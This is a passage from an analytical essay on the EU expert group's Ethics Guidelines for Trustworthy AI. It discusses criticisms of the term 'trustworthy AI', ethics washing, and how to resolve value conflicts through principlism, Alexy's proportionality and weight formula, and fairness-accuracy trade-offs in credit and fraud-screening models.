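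In April 2020 Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna who was also in the Commission's expert group, assessed the Commission's White Paper on AI. *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, in Tagesspiegel Background, summarises their complaint as a failure by the Commission to listen to its own experts. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf", a line quoted in Freiman's *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’* (2022). A year later the Commission proposed the AI Act, so anyone who hoped that the Guidelines would prevent regulation was disappointed. The Guidelines may still have delayed it, but we can't tell unless we know how fast the Commission would have moved without them.

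Proving ethics washing would not settle whether the Guidelines are good. A company may support a fairness requirement for cynical reasons, and the requirement may still be right. In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, van Maanen (2022) notes that some scholars want to replace ethics with other tools because of ethics washing, while others warn against turning criticism of the practice into criticism of ethics itself.

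Metzinger was not proud of the compromise but called it "nevertheless the best in the world on the subject", and said that the United States and China had nothing comparable. This concession about the content was probably fair at the time, since the OECD published its principles only a month later and Smuha describes them as more abstract and less demanding. The concession is limited, because the guidelines are voluntary and Metzinger wanted rules that were binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate.

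Access Now took a similar position in a friendlier tone. It supported the group's values and objectives but called the Guidelines a first step. Its most specific complaint, about robustness, was that technology companies like to blame hacks or bugs for the harm their algorithms do, when the advertising business model that makes the algorithms profitable also invites the abuse. It argued that making such a system more robust would not help, since the system is working as intended. Access Now also answered the group's warning against treating ethics as a list of boxes to tick. It wrote that open-ended reflection has its place, but only after an organisation has ticked every box for legal and human rights compliance.

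### Can AI be trustworthy?

Metzinger's other objection, which doesn't depend on the group's membership, is that trustworthy AI is "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

Freiman traces this view to a distinction philosophers draw between trust and mere reliance. Someone who steps into a lift relies on it to reach the right floor. If it gets stuck, she may be angry, but the lift has not betrayed her. If a friend promises to collect her from hospital and doesn't bother to come, she can rightly feel betrayed, because he knew she was counting on him. On this account, trusting someone means expecting them not only to perform well but also to respond to being trusted, out of goodwill or because they made a commitment. Current AI systems, the argument goes, have neither goodwill nor commitments, so people can rely on them but cannot trust them.

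Critics add that if people think of a system as trustworthy, they may see it as responsible when something goes wrong and pay less attention to the people who designed, bought, audited and maintained it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whose work Freiman discusses, thinks that any company that builds AI should have to answer for it, just as a manufacturer does when its self-driving car causes an accident. She argues that people have no reason to trust the machine when they can hold the company to account.

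Philosophers have defended the term too. Matthias Braun, Hannah Bleher and Patrik Hummel, whom Freiman also discusses, object that people trust prostheses, guide dogs and institutions, which are not human beings. A guide dog responds to its owner, and institutions consist of people who can keep or break commitments, so critics could accept trust in both without accepting trust in machines. A prosthesis is closer to an AI system, but critics can say that its wearer only relies on it, or trusts the people who made it.

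The group had already heard the objection during the consultation, when Loi asked whether the AI, the people behind it, or both were supposed to be trustworthy. Smuha reports that the group responded by adding a paragraph. In the final text, trustworthiness covers "all actors and processes that are part of the system's socio-technical context". A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people and organisations that make and use it. For a hospital's diagnostic software, that includes the developers, the hospital managers who bought it and the doctors who act on its results.

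The group grants that trust concerns people and says that it means those people as well as the software, which is a good answer to the charge of conceptual nonsense. Its definition also answers another of Metzinger's arguments, that an untrustworthy government or company with robust AI will just behave unethically more effectively. Under that definition, a robust system is not trustworthy unless it is also lawful and ethical and the organisation behind it deserves trust.

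However, the group does not keep to the wider meaning. It hopes for a competitive advantage from "embedding Trustworthy AI in their products and services". This wording treats trustworthiness as a product feature, like encryption, and leaves out the manufacturer's own honesty. Readers who see "trustworthy AI" in a sales brochure will probably take it to describe the product, whatever the group wrote in its introduction. Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, argues that official use of human terms such as "trustworthy AI" risks shaping public opinion in harmful ways. She also rejects the excuse that laypeople already think of AI in human terms, arguing that the evidence for this is weaker than its defenders suggest and that popular beliefs about AI may not be consistent.

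The claim about responsibility is the weakest part of the critics' case. Freiman argues that misplaced trust leads people to assign moral and legal responsibility wrongly, but gives no case of anyone escaping liability because a system was called trustworthy. People have long called cars and banks trustworthy and still sued the companies. The Guidelines also place their duties on developers and deployers. Still, the danger seems more realistic for a chatbot that talks like a person than for a car.

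Mark Ryan, co-author of the review of 91 guidelines, proposes replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". That would be more accurate, but it would lose the moral part of the idea, since a system that reliably identifies dissidents for a dictatorship is reliable AI. Freiman thinks the change is unlikely because "trustworthy AI" is already too common, and recommends that critics focus on the people and institutions behind AI and on whether the public has a say over them.

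### More trust or better reasons for distrust

The socio-technical answer settles who is to be trusted, but not whether more trust is a good aim. Reinhardt (2022) raises a more damaging objection on that question in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*. She examined roughly 100 AI guidelines and found that nearly all treat trust as something good that organisations should build, and few mention that it can be dangerous. Most present trust as a means to something else, usually the benefits to society of using more AI. The expert group likewise argues for trust as a way to get people to adopt AI.

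Reinhardt replies that being trustworthy is different from being trusted, since people trust swindlers and distrust honest officials. A pleasant human voice makes people more likely to trust a voice assistant, although it is no evidence of how the assistant works or who receives the recordings. A company that wants trust can either deserve it, which is expensive, or appear to deserve it. Even a company that does everything right may not be trusted, because that is up to other people. A company that behaves ethically only to gain trust therefore loses its reason to do so if people still don't trust it.

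Reinhardt and Loi both point out that trust matters most where people cannot or do not check. Someone who fully understood how a system reached its decision would have less need to trust it, so the transparency the group demands might reduce the need for trust as much as it increases trust. Both effects are possible because different people do the checking and the trusting. A patient who cannot interpret a system's test results can reasonably trust an inspector who has read them, but only if there are such inspectors.

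Reinhardt reaches roughly this conclusion. She argues that democracies are built on organised distrust, with courts and parliaments checking governments because nobody should have to rely on a government's good character. She suggests that AI may need binding standards and compulsory audits more than it needs trust. The group's requirements include auditability and redress, which are forms of organised distrust. The group presents them as part of trust, and it could not make either compulsory.

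Reinhardt also thinks that "trustworthy" has become a label for everything people would like AI to be, from secure to good for the environment. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper based on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, offers an explanation for why nobody has agreed on a definition, distinguishing four worldviews. Technocrats see trust as something to measure. Others see it as a relationship, a kind of social contract that respects people's agency. Critical thinkers focus on who holds power over whom, and pragmatists on everyday verification. Excellent test results for a hospital's AI system might satisfy a technocrat, while a critical thinker would still want to know who had bought the system and why the nurses had no say.

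If the paper is right, a better definition would not end the disagreement, because people would disagree about the definition too. Its evidence comes from leaders at a single university, so it is better evidence that the four views exist than of how many people hold each. The paper recommends a pluralistic approach that acknowledges the contradictions. That is sensible for a research institute, but a regulator who has to approve or reject a product needs to decide which kind of evidence counts.

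### Trustworthy AI as an empty signifier

Stamboliev and Christiaens think the vagueness of "trustworthy AI" was useful, and they ask to whom it was useful. They borrow the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an empty signifier, a term whose meaning stays open so that groups with different aims can unite behind it. In their example, some environmentalists want cleaner technology and continued economic growth, while others want the economy to shrink, but both can support "sustainability" as long as nobody defines it. The term still has meaning because it holds the coalition together.

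They argue that "trustworthy AI" united legal experts, ethicists and the AI industry in the same way, and they match these groups with the term's three components (lawful, ethical and robust, respectively). A company that reads "trustworthy" mainly as "robust" can sign the same text as an ethicist who reads it mainly as "ethical". This fits Smuha's account of the drafting and suggests that a precise definition might have prevented the group from agreeing.

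Laclau holds, however, that one member of a coalition always leads and presents its own view as everyone's, which he calls hegemony. Stamboliev and Christiaens argue that industry leads in this case, and they support this with a close reading of the Guidelines and the later policy recommendations.

Some critics of the guidelines first look at the order in which innovation and ethics appear. The group that wrote the guidelines discusses how best to support the development of AI, and says that the use of AI "raises several ethical challenges". On their reading, this means that industry innovates first and ethics is brought in afterwards to limit the damage. They find a similar view of work in the policy recommendations, which say governments should help employees retrain for an economy with more AI. These critics see little room in the recommendations for employees who would rather refuse algorithmic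 management.

This reading is somewhat selective. The group asks developers to build in the requirements from the earliest design phase, and even Klöver and Fanta, who are critical of industry, highlight its demand that organisations assess the effects on fundamental rights before they develop a system. The criticism still seems fair in one respect, because ethics is considered only after someone has decided what to build.

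Their second argument is better. The group discusses conflicts between ethical principles, such as autonomy and prevention of harm, but says little about conflicts between ethics and profit. Stamboliev and Christiaens mention an Amazon recruitment tool that turned out to be biased against women. They see this as a conflict between fairness and a cheap way to sort applications, not between two ethical principles. The Guidelines' discussion of how to weigh principles would be of little help to a manager with that problem, because the pressure to save money is not a principle. The omission makes it easy to present a commercial preference as an ethical dilemma, for example by calling it the value of efficiency.

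The third argument is that the checklist leaves assessment to the company itself. It is written for managers, as the paper notes, and the group's list of people to involve includes management, human resources and quality assurance, all inside the organisation. Employees will rarely tell their employer that its business model is wrong. In the group's defence, instructions have to address the people who can carry them out, and this does not mean favouring them, just as a speed limit does not favour drivers. But a company that uses the checklist also judges its own answers, whereas drivers do not decide whether they were speeding.

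All three arguments treat ethics and industry as separate camps. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is blurred in practice and says it follows the group's own division. But that division was never really between camps. Patients want robust medical software at least as much as its manufacturer does, and Floridi and Dignum, both on the ethical side, opposed Metzinger over long-term risks. The theory also poses a problem, because if every coalition has a leader, the paper was certain to find one, and only its reading of the text can show that the leader was industry. The paper describes that reading as partial and does not claim that ethics has no authority in the Guidelines. A modest version of its conclusion is well supported: the group left commercial interests largely unexamined and gave companies the job of assessing themselves.

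Stamboliev and Christiaens see three possible futures. Ethicists could go on bargaining from a weak position, industry could absorb ethics completely and keep it for show, or ethicists could openly fight for their own definition of trustworthy AI. They prefer the fight, even if that makes systems less robust. That preference is odd, because a system that fails unpredictably can hurt people whatever values its designers held. They argue more persuasively that when groups want different things, debating the difference openly gives voters and legislators a clearer choice than agreeing on a word.

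### Animals, the environment and people elsewhere

Neither industry nor the ethicists in this dispute question that AI should serve human beings. Someone who thinks suffering matters wherever it occurs will object that the priority the group gives humans is arbitrary. If causing a person pain is wrong because pain is bad for whoever feels it, causing a pig pain is wrong for the same reason. The pig's pain may matter less if it is milder or shorter, but not because the pig is not human.

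The group partly answers this by extending the prevention of harm beyond people. In the draft, it leaves open whether the Earth's resources have value in themselves or only for people, and argues that developers should be environmentally aware in either case. In the final text, the group goes further and writes that "other sentient beings and the environment should be also considered as stakeholders" (quoted in PANELFIT's *Societal and environmental well-being*). This means that animals able to feel count for their own sake.

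The European Commission's summary has a weaker version, in which AI systems should take into account the environment, "including other living beings". The difference could matter if, for example, a poultry farm uses cameras and AI to keep more hens in the same barn without losing more of them to disease. The farm may use less land and energy per egg, which is good for the environment, but each hen has less space. The hens' discomfort is a reason against the system if they are stakeholders, but it is easy to overlook if they are merely part of the environment. Even as stakeholders, though, hens cannot answer consultations or demand redress.

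Human primacy can also be read more sympathetically. In the draft, the group cites as a precedent the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on medicine and biology. There, the primacy of the human being means that a person's welfare comes before the interests of society or science alone. The principle protects patients from researchers and does not rank people above animals. Read this way, "human-centric" mainly means that people should not be sacrificed to technology, which a defender of animals can accept. However, the group's own wording is broader and covers economic and social life generally.

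In a footnote to the draft, the group warned that artificial consciousness, if possible, could create large amounts of suffering, and that some future AI systems might need rights. The footnote was in the section on long-term risks, which the group later cut. The phrase "other sentient beings" in the final version is broad enough to include such systems, although there is no sign that the group intended this.

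Workers overseas are also easy to overlook in guidelines written for Europe. The draft mentions, again in a footnote, that minerals for the batteries in AI devices often come from uncertified mines in poor countries, where people suffer inhumane treatment. Access Now adds that some supposedly automated services depend on cheap and exploited labour overseas. Reinhardt found that guidelines rarely connect the trustworthiness of an AI system with the conditions in which people produce it. Miners have the human rights on which the group bases its principles, but they neither use the system nor are subject to its decisions, so a company could easily complete its assessment without considering them.

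## What the guidelines say to do when values conflict

The expert group expected its principles to conflict. Its example is predictive policing, in which police use software to forecast where crimes will happen or who is likely to commit them. The software may reduce crime, which would serve the principle of prevention of harm, but it works through surveillance that limits people's liberty and privacy, which conflicts with respect for human autonomy. The group gives rules for deciding whether the police should use such software, but does not make the decision itself.

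### The rules on conflict

The group lists the four principles without ranking them, in the order the matching rights appear in the EU Charter. It calls the seven requirements equally important, but says organisations must consider the context when applying them. It says tensions between principles have "no fixed solution" and, in line with the EU's commitment to democracy and due process, calls for methods of "accountable deliberation" to deal with them. It does not expect AI practitioners to find the right solution from the principles alone, but expects them to rely on reasons and evidence rather than intuition.

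The instructions under the accountability requirement are more detailed. An organisation should identify the interests and values its system affects, acknowledge any trade-off between them, and assess the risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights. It should document the reasons for its decision. Whoever decides must answer for how they made the trade-off and keep reviewing the decision.

The organisation must not balance absolute rights, such as human dignity, against anything else. If it can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, it should not develop, deploy or use the system "in that form".

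Suppose that two police forces follow all of these rules. Each records that the software would limit residents' privacy, estimates how much crime it would prevent, writes down its reasons, and makes a named officer responsible for the decision. With the same figures, one force buys the software and the other does not. Both have complied, because the rules are mostly about how to decide.

Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019), in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a policy brief from the German think tank cep, wanted the Guidelines to include solutions or examples for such trade-offs. They also wanted developers to tell the public how they had resolved them, which they thought would neither harm companies nor burden them much. The second proposal would probably achieve more, because residents can dispute a reason only if they have seen it. But it is more likely to harm companies than the brief suggests,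 because a company that publishes its decision to accept more errors in return for lower costs gives future claimants evidence to use in court.

### Whether the rules fit together

Two requirements can be equally important even if one sometimes outweighs the other. Transparency and safety may matter equally across all AI systems, even though safety matters more in a pacemaker and transparency matters more in a system that advises on parole. The group seems to mean this when it mentions context.

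Dignity's absolute status is harder to reconcile with the group's unranked principles. Dignity is a right, not one of the four principles, so the group can put it first without ranking the principles. But it writes that certain rights "and correlated principles" are absolute, and it links dignity to the principle of autonomy. In the group's own example of a tension, the police would limit autonomy, so at most some core of autonomy can be exempt from being weighed against other principles.

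The rule against going ahead without an acceptable trade-off is consistent with the claim that there is no fixed solution, since a problem can have several acceptable solutions or none. But an organisation must know what would make a solution acceptable before it can conclude that there are none. Apart from dignity, the group offers little guidance on this except that overall benefits should substantially exceed individual risks. The words "in that form" leave room for redesign. For example, a police force that cannot justify keeping files on residents could try a forecast based only on the streets where people have reported burglaries.

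The group is also unclear about who deliberates. It connects "accountable deliberation" with open political participation, which suggests a public process. Under accountability, however, a decision-maker inside the organisation makes the trade-off and documents it. Residents would take part in the first process, but in the second someone may only have to identify their interests.

Petersen suspects that there is a hierarchy of values after all. He points to the sentence that calls AI a means to human flourishing and also mentions progress and innovation. He thinks these aims might come before values such as transparency and privacy, so that an organisation could violate privacy whenever this increased human flourishing. This reads too much into the sentence. Calling AI a means to an end does not imply that the end outranks other values, just as calling a car a means of getting to places does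 not imply that arriving matters more than the safety of pedestrians.

Petersen's distinction between superficial and genuine conflicts is more useful. A superficial conflict disappears once people specify what the values require. For example, if a company wants to keep its sentencing algorithm secret, accuracy and transparency seem to conflict, but transparency may not require the company to show every detail to everyone. A genuine conflict remains however carefully people define the values. Petersen adds that organisations that tried to avoid the problem by rejecting every system that involves a conflict would probably never use AI.

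In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) urged people working on AI ethics to focus on tensions between values, since agreeing on principles is only a starting point. They compared AI ethics with bioethics, where people have argued for decades about how to resolve conflicts between principles.

### Specifying and balancing in medical ethics

Beauchamp and Childress developed principlism for medicine, and its four principles later influenced the expert group's list. According to Beauchamp in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, the principles are firm obligations, stronger than rules of thumb but weaker than absolute requirements. Someone can set one aside only when a conflicting obligation overrides it.

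People can sometimes avoid overriding a principle by specifying the principles in conflict, which means adding detail about when, where and to whom they apply. Beauchamp's example is a doctor who also does research. As a researcher she should produce knowledge that helps future patients, and as a clinician she should do what is best for her present ones. A hospital could forbid doctors to use their own patients in research. If that would prevent valuable studies, it could instead allow doctors to do both, provided they tell patients about the two roles and any conflict of interest. Neither rule follows from the original principles, and Beauchamp acknowledges that people partly invent such rules.

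A city could specify the principles in the policing case by letting the police forecast burglaries from crime reports but forbidding them to keep files on people they don't suspect of anything. Or it could instead allow those files if a judge approves each one. Both rules narrow the same principles, so the principles alone cannot settle which is better. Beauchamp tests a new rule by reflective equilibrium, which means it has to fit the norms and judgements that people already accept. This rules out some proposals, but two cities with different views about the police could find that different rules fit best.

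Specification also has to end at some point. Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* examines the challenge from the uncodifiability thesis, roughly the view that no set of rules can capture everything morality requires. If the thesis is right, some cases will fall outside the city's rules, however many it writes.

In these cases principlists rely on balancing, that is, reasoning about which norm should prevail. *Compassionate Principlism* retells Beauchamp and Childress's story of a doctor who has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient in urgent need. She considers whether the trip can wait and whether a colleague could take over. If the patient will probably die without her, the patient's need outweighs the promise.

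Beauchamp and Childress also set conditions for overriding a norm, so that balancing is not just a matter of how someone feels. *Challenging Operations*, a paper on ethical decisions by humanitarian aid workers, lists the six conditions from the 2009 edition of their book:

1. There are better reasons to follow the overriding norm than the one that gives way.
2. The infringement has a realistic chance of achieving its aim.
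3. No morally preferable alternative is available.
4. The infringement is the smallest that will achieve the aim.
5. Those who decide have minimised its negative effects.
6. They have treated everyone affected impartially.

These conditions would already rule out much predictive policing. A police force with no evidence that the software works fails the second condition. One that never considered better street lighting has not shown that it meets the third, and one that keeps data on residents for ten years when one year would do fails the fourth.

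The conditions are less helpful when the alternatives harm different values. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the illustrative example of a bank that identifies customers by voice. Adding images of their faces would make the system 10% more accurate but reduce privacy. Using a deep neural network, a more complex kind of model, would make it 5% more accurate but harder to explain. If the bank needs only the 5% improvement, the fourth condition requires choosing the smaller infringement. To do that, the bank must know whether losing some explainability is worse than losing some privacy, which was the original question.

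Sanderson and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about the first condition. One team might justify a trade-off by its total benefits, while another might favour whatever most helps the people who are worst off, and both could meet the six conditions. They add that AI development lacks medicine's common goals, its long professional history with clearly described duties, and its stronger professional accountability. A doctor who balances values badly may have to explain the decision to colleagues trained in the same duties, which a software developer usually doesn't have to do.

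### Proportionality in rights law

Courts use a similar method when a law or an official decision limits a right. The expert group borrows part of this method in its discussion of fairness, where it asks practitioners to keep means proportionate to ends. A footnote compares disproportionate measures to using a sledgehammer to crack a nut.

In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) sets out the three parts of the proportionality test. The measure must be suitable, meaning it helps achieve its aim; necessary, meaning no milder measure would work as well; and proportionate in the narrow sense, meaning the gain justifies the damage to the right. The second of principlism's six conditions roughly matches suitability, the third and fourth match necessity, and the first matches proportionality in the narrow sense.

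The necessity test rules out fewer measures than it seems to. *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* accepts that the least infringing of several equally effective measures is the best one, other things being equal. But it points out that using two measures together might bring greater net benefits than using the milder one alone. A police force could therefore accept that street lighting prevents as many burglaries as the software and still argue for both. Whether the extra crime prevention justifies the surveillance is then decided at the last step.

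Alexy's rule at that step is that the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. His first example is a case in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether the state could make tobacco companies print health warnings. The court thought the warnings interfered only lightly with the companies' freedom to pursue their trade, while the health risks of smoking were serious. It called the result obvious. A total ban on tobacco would have been a serious interference, so the answer would have been much less clear.

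Alexy's second example involves interests that are harder to measure than deaths or sales. A satirical magazine, *Titanic*, had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple", and a lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The constitutional court considered the damages a serious interference with free expression. It found that "born Murderer" was a moderate insult at most, because it belonged to a running joke about people's birth names, and did not justify damages. It found that "cripple" was a serious attack on the officer's personality right, so the damages for that insult could stand. People can dispute both classifications, but the court gave reasons for them, which Alexy takes as evidence that balancing can be rational.

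### The weight formula

Alexy expresses this reasoning in a formula. Call the right that a measure limits 1 and the principle it serves 2:

W = (I₁ · W₁ · R₁) / (I₂ · W₂ · R₂)

I₁ is the intensity of the interference with the right, and I₂ is how badly the other principle would suffer without the measure. W₁ and W₂ are abstract weights, meaning how important each principle is apart from the case. All four are scored 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). R₁ and R₂ rate the factual assumptions on each side as reliable (1), plausible (1/2) or not evidently false (1/4). The right prevails if W is above 1, the measure prevails if W is below 1, and they tie if W is exactly 1.

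Now suppose a police force wants software that monitors residents closely. The interference with privacy is serious (4) and certain to happen (1), and privacy has moderate abstract weight (2). The crimes the force hopes to prevent are also serious (4), and crime reduction also has moderate abstract weight (2), but the evidence that the software prevents crime is poor (1/4).

| Assumption about crime reduction | Privacy | Crime reduction | W | Result |
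|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor evidence | 4 · 2 · 1 = 8 | 4 · 2 · 1/4 = 2 | 4 | Privacy prevails |
| Reliable evidence | 4 · 2 · 1 = 8 | 4 · 2 · 1 = 8 | 1 | Tie |
| Reliable evidence and double the abstract weight | 4 · 2 · 1 = 8 | 4 · 4 · 1 = 16 | 0.5 | Policing prevails |

Good trials of the software could justify the move from the first row to the second, but not the move to the third, which depends on how much crime reduction matters compared with privacy in general. Someone who wanted the software could also reach 0.5 by keeping the abstract weights and rating the surveillance as moderate instead of serious. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the scores contain the value judgement.

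The scores depend on several earlier judgements. The software might barely affect most of the 200,000 residents but put 400 of them under constant watch. The interference is then 1 for the average resident and 4 for those 400. The calculation also leaves out discrimination, although the software may send officers mainly to districts where minorities live. Alexy notes that cases with more than two principles need a more elaborate formula, so the choice of which two to include affects the result.

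Alexy himself says that the real premises are judgements, not numbers, and that the formula does nothing directly to justify them. But it does show which judgements a decision depends on. In his example, the German court upheld a ban on cannabis although it found the evidence for the ban merely plausible. If public health was at most a serious concern and the abstract weights were equal, the public health side of the calculation was at most 4 · 1/2 = 2. The court must therefore have considered the interference with liberty no more than moderate, although it never said so. Residents could apply the same calculation to a police force that buys software on merely plausible evidence, and ask why it considers the surveillance only a moderate interference.

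The formula is also clearer than the Guidelines about how to treat weak evidence. The group asks for evidence-based reflection but does not say what should happen when the evidence is weak. Alexy holds that a more serious interference with a right needs more certain premises. If the abstract weights were equal and the surveillance was certain to occur, a police force with evidence in the lowest class could at best achieve a tie, even if the crimes were serious and the surveillance light. However, weak evidence also reduces the weight given to harms. If the crime reduction were certain but the harm was only suspected, such as people avoiding lawful protests, the harm would count for less, which a cautious regulator might not accept.

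Gorzoni's *Structuring balancing within rational standards* applies the formula to a real decision on data screening, a case close to the group's example. In data screening, police search large collections of personal data for people who fit a profile. In 2006 the German court ruled that the police could do this to prevent crime only if there was a concrete danger to something as important as people's lives. The general threat of terrorism after September 2001 was not enough.

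The formula, however, differs from the test that courts apply. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's theory only partly describes what the German court does, and is a poor fit for cases where the court strikes down a statute. So a flaw in the formula is not necessarily a flaw in proportionality.

### Values without a common scale

One objection to all balancing is that some values are incommensurable, meaning they cannot be measured on a common scale. A police force, for example, has no scale for working out how many prevented burglaries are worth a year of watching one resident.

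Alexy replies that courts compare an insult with a sum of money indirectly, by how important each is from the point of view of the constitution. A shared point of view and a rough scale make the two comparable. People dispute what the constitution requires, but he says that if they can argue about it rationally, they already share that point of view.

This fairly describes what judges do, but it is less useful for the Guidelines. People with different moral views may agree on the group's list of rights but not on what makes one violation worse than another, and they have no constitution to refer to.

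A better reply is that people can compare things without a common scale. The doctor in the library story can see, without any unit of importance, that her patient's life matters more than the outing. This easy case shows that incommensurability does not rule out every comparison, but it does not show that hard comparisons, such as the one facing the two police forces with the same figures, are possible.

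The objection applies more strongly to the formula than to the doctor, because multiplication requires more than a ranking. If only the intensities differ, knowing that serious is worse than moderate is enough. But suppose privacy scores moderate for both intensity and abstract weight, while crime reduction scores serious for intensity and light for abstract weight. On Alexy's scale of 1, 2 and 4, both sides score 4 and tie. On a scale of 1, 2 and 3, the same judgments give privacy 4 and crime reduction 3, so privacy wins.

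Alexy doubles the value at each step of his scale to fit the idea that rights resist interference more and more strongly as it gets worse. On a finer scale with nine steps, he considers life imprisonment for throwing a cigar stub into the street, a very serious interference for a very slight reason. Numbering the steps from 1 to 9 and subtracting gives freedom a lead of 8, while doubling at each step and dividing gives it a weight of 256. The idea is plausible, but many scales other than doubling would fit it. The legal scholar Thomas Riehm objects that the way Alexy forms the scale is not transparent. Sanderson and colleagues make a related point about AI teams that rank designs by a weighted score. The weights can reflect what matters to the organisation, and it is hard to express something like a degree of equality as a precise number.

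Ties are also hard to interpret. If two options were exactly equal in value, a slight improvement to one would make it the better option. Yet a city that cannot decide between more privacy and less crime would probably still be undecided if the software prevented one more burglary a year. Philosophers have used cases like this to argue that such options are incomparable, or only roughly comparable, rather than equal. Alexy's three grades suit these cases quite well, since one burglary would not move crime reduction into a higher grade. A tie in his formula means that the reasons are too close to separate on a coarse scale.

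Petersen thinks decision-makers should accept that some conflicts cannot be resolved. He says a ranking of values would help in theory, but he has found no detailed one for AI. He also argues that reducing all values to one, such as well-being, moves the disagreement to what well-being is and which system would increase it. He admits that it is hard to know whether a conflict is irresolvable or just difficult, and that someone still has to choose a policy. He proposes a democratic process in which everyone the technology affects can be heard. This fits the group's "accountable deliberation", but it suits a public decision about police software far better than a company's choice between two models.

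### Rights that nobody may weigh

Other critics object to weighing rights even if it is possible. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom Alexy argues against in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, holds that balancing is irrational and deprives rights of their force. A right is supposed to protect people even when others would benefit from ignoring their interests. If the police may monitor a resident whenever the benefits are large enough, her right to privacy seems to be just another consideration to weigh.

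Alexy replies to the charge of irrationality that balancing has a structure, which he set out in the formula. On the force of rights, he uses the *Titanic* case to argue that balancing itself produces firm limits. Calling a disabled man a cripple in public humiliates him and undermines his dignity, and hardly any opposing reason could be strong enough to justify a harm that serious.

The expert group disagrees with Alexy that dignity can be outweighed in rare cases, and excludes it from the balancing altogether. The difference would matter in an extreme case, such as a hijacked plane. In 2006 the German court struck down a law that let the air force shoot one down, partly because the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects to save people on the ground. If the passengers' dignity could be weighed against the number of people on the ground, a large enough number might justify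 shooting down the plane, but an absolute rule would forbid it however many people were at risk.

Absolute limits must be applied before anyone scores anything, so much depends on whether dignity is at stake. A map of streets with many burglaries treats nobody as an object, but a list that ranks residents by their risk of offending comes much closer to the sifting, sorting and scoring of people that the group warns against. If the list violates dignity, the police force must drop it even if it works perfectly, but the group leaves the force to decide whether it does.

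A legislature could take the decision away from the police force by passing a rule, such as a ban on scoring people who aren't suspected of a crime. *The Construction of Constitutional Rights* (2012) describes a general version of this idea, in which constitutional rights are rules that courts apply essentially without balancing. But whoever writes the rule and its exceptions still has to weigh the values.

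Courts also face the opposite complaint. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* reports the German lawyer Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde's view that judges who test statutes for proportionality take over decisions that belong to the democratic process. Alexy can answer part of this complaint, because a tie leaves the legislature free to choose. In the second row of the table, a parliament could allow or forbid the software, and a court should accept either decision. A company that reaches a tie has no mandate from voters to make that choice.

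In *Robert Alexy's balancing*, Peixoto worries about the power the method gives judges, who identify the principles, interpret them and decide how much each weighs. Judges at least hear both sides and publish their reasons, whereas a police force can follow the Guidelines without publishing the reasons it documents.

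## Trade-offs for developers: fairness, privacy, explanation and oversight

An organisation that follows the expert group's rules will document its trade-offs, but it may document one that doesn't exist. A bank could report that it accepted unequal results for men and women to keep its model accurate, when a better model would have been fairer and just as accurate. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, complained that the Guidelines wrongly present AI as a technology that requires ethical trade-offs. Better design can remove some of the conflicts that developers report, but at least one is mathematically unavoidable.

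### Telling a trade-off from a poor design

Suppose the bank tests four models for approving loans. It measures how often each one predicts repayment correctly, and the gap between men's and women's approval rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 12 points |
| 2 | 90% | 6 points |
| 3 | 88% | 2 points |
| 4 | 86% | 5 points |

Model 2 is as accurate as model 1 and has half the gap, so the bank would gain nothing by choosing model 1. If it did choose model 1, the larger gap would result from a poor design rather than a conflict between fairness and accuracy. Model 3 is more accurate than model 4 and has a smaller gap. Only the choice between models 2 and 3 is a trade-off, because the bank would have to give up 2 points of accuracy to narrow the gap by 4 points. These two models form the Pareto frontier, the set of designs for which improving one value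 means losing some of another.

The bank's frontier covers only the models it tried, so a less thorough search can make a trade-off look worse than it is. In *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), researchers trained many models on data about incomes, German borrowers and American mortgage applicants. One of the mortgage models was about as accurate as the best one, but it was not on the frontier because another model was both more accurate and fairer. Some of the most accurate models came from techniques meant to reduce disparities, because looking for fair models had made the whole search more thorough.

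In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) considered every possible rule for turning what a decision-maker knows about people into yes-or-no decisions, and worked out the frontier of best achievable trade-offs between fairness and performance. They showed that the frontier's position depends on the population, on what the decisions are worth to each side, and on the chosen measure of fairness, but not on the technical method. They took the information about each person as given, so a bank that learned something more useful about its applicants could still do better.

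The rules on this frontier are cut-offs that can differ between groups. The bank might lend to men who are at least 70% likely to repay and to women who are at least 65% likely. Under some fairness measures, the best rule even accepts people who are less likely to repay and rejects more reliable people in the same group, which other researchers have called cherry-picking. A design on the frontier can still be unacceptable, because the measure of fairness may be a bad one.

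The amount of accuracy a system loses when it is made fairer also varies a lot. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports that on German credit data, one fairness measure improved by nearly 50% with a 2% loss in accuracy. On data from COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, the same improvement came with a loss of nearly 33%. Developers have to measure the loss on their own systems, since they can't learn it from the Guidelines or from somebody else's product.

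*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes a proposal to require companies to make a reasonable search for a fairer model, rather than leaving that search to the people who sue them. This seems right, since the company, unlike a rejected applicant, has the data and can retrain the model.

### Fairness against fairness

No search can remove the conflict between some measures of fairness. Suppose a city uses a tool to screen benefit claims for fraud, and compares two groups of 100 people. Fifty people in group A and 20 in group B have committed fraud. In each group, the tool catches 80% of those who committed fraud, and 80% of the people it flags are guilty, so it seems to treat the groups equally.

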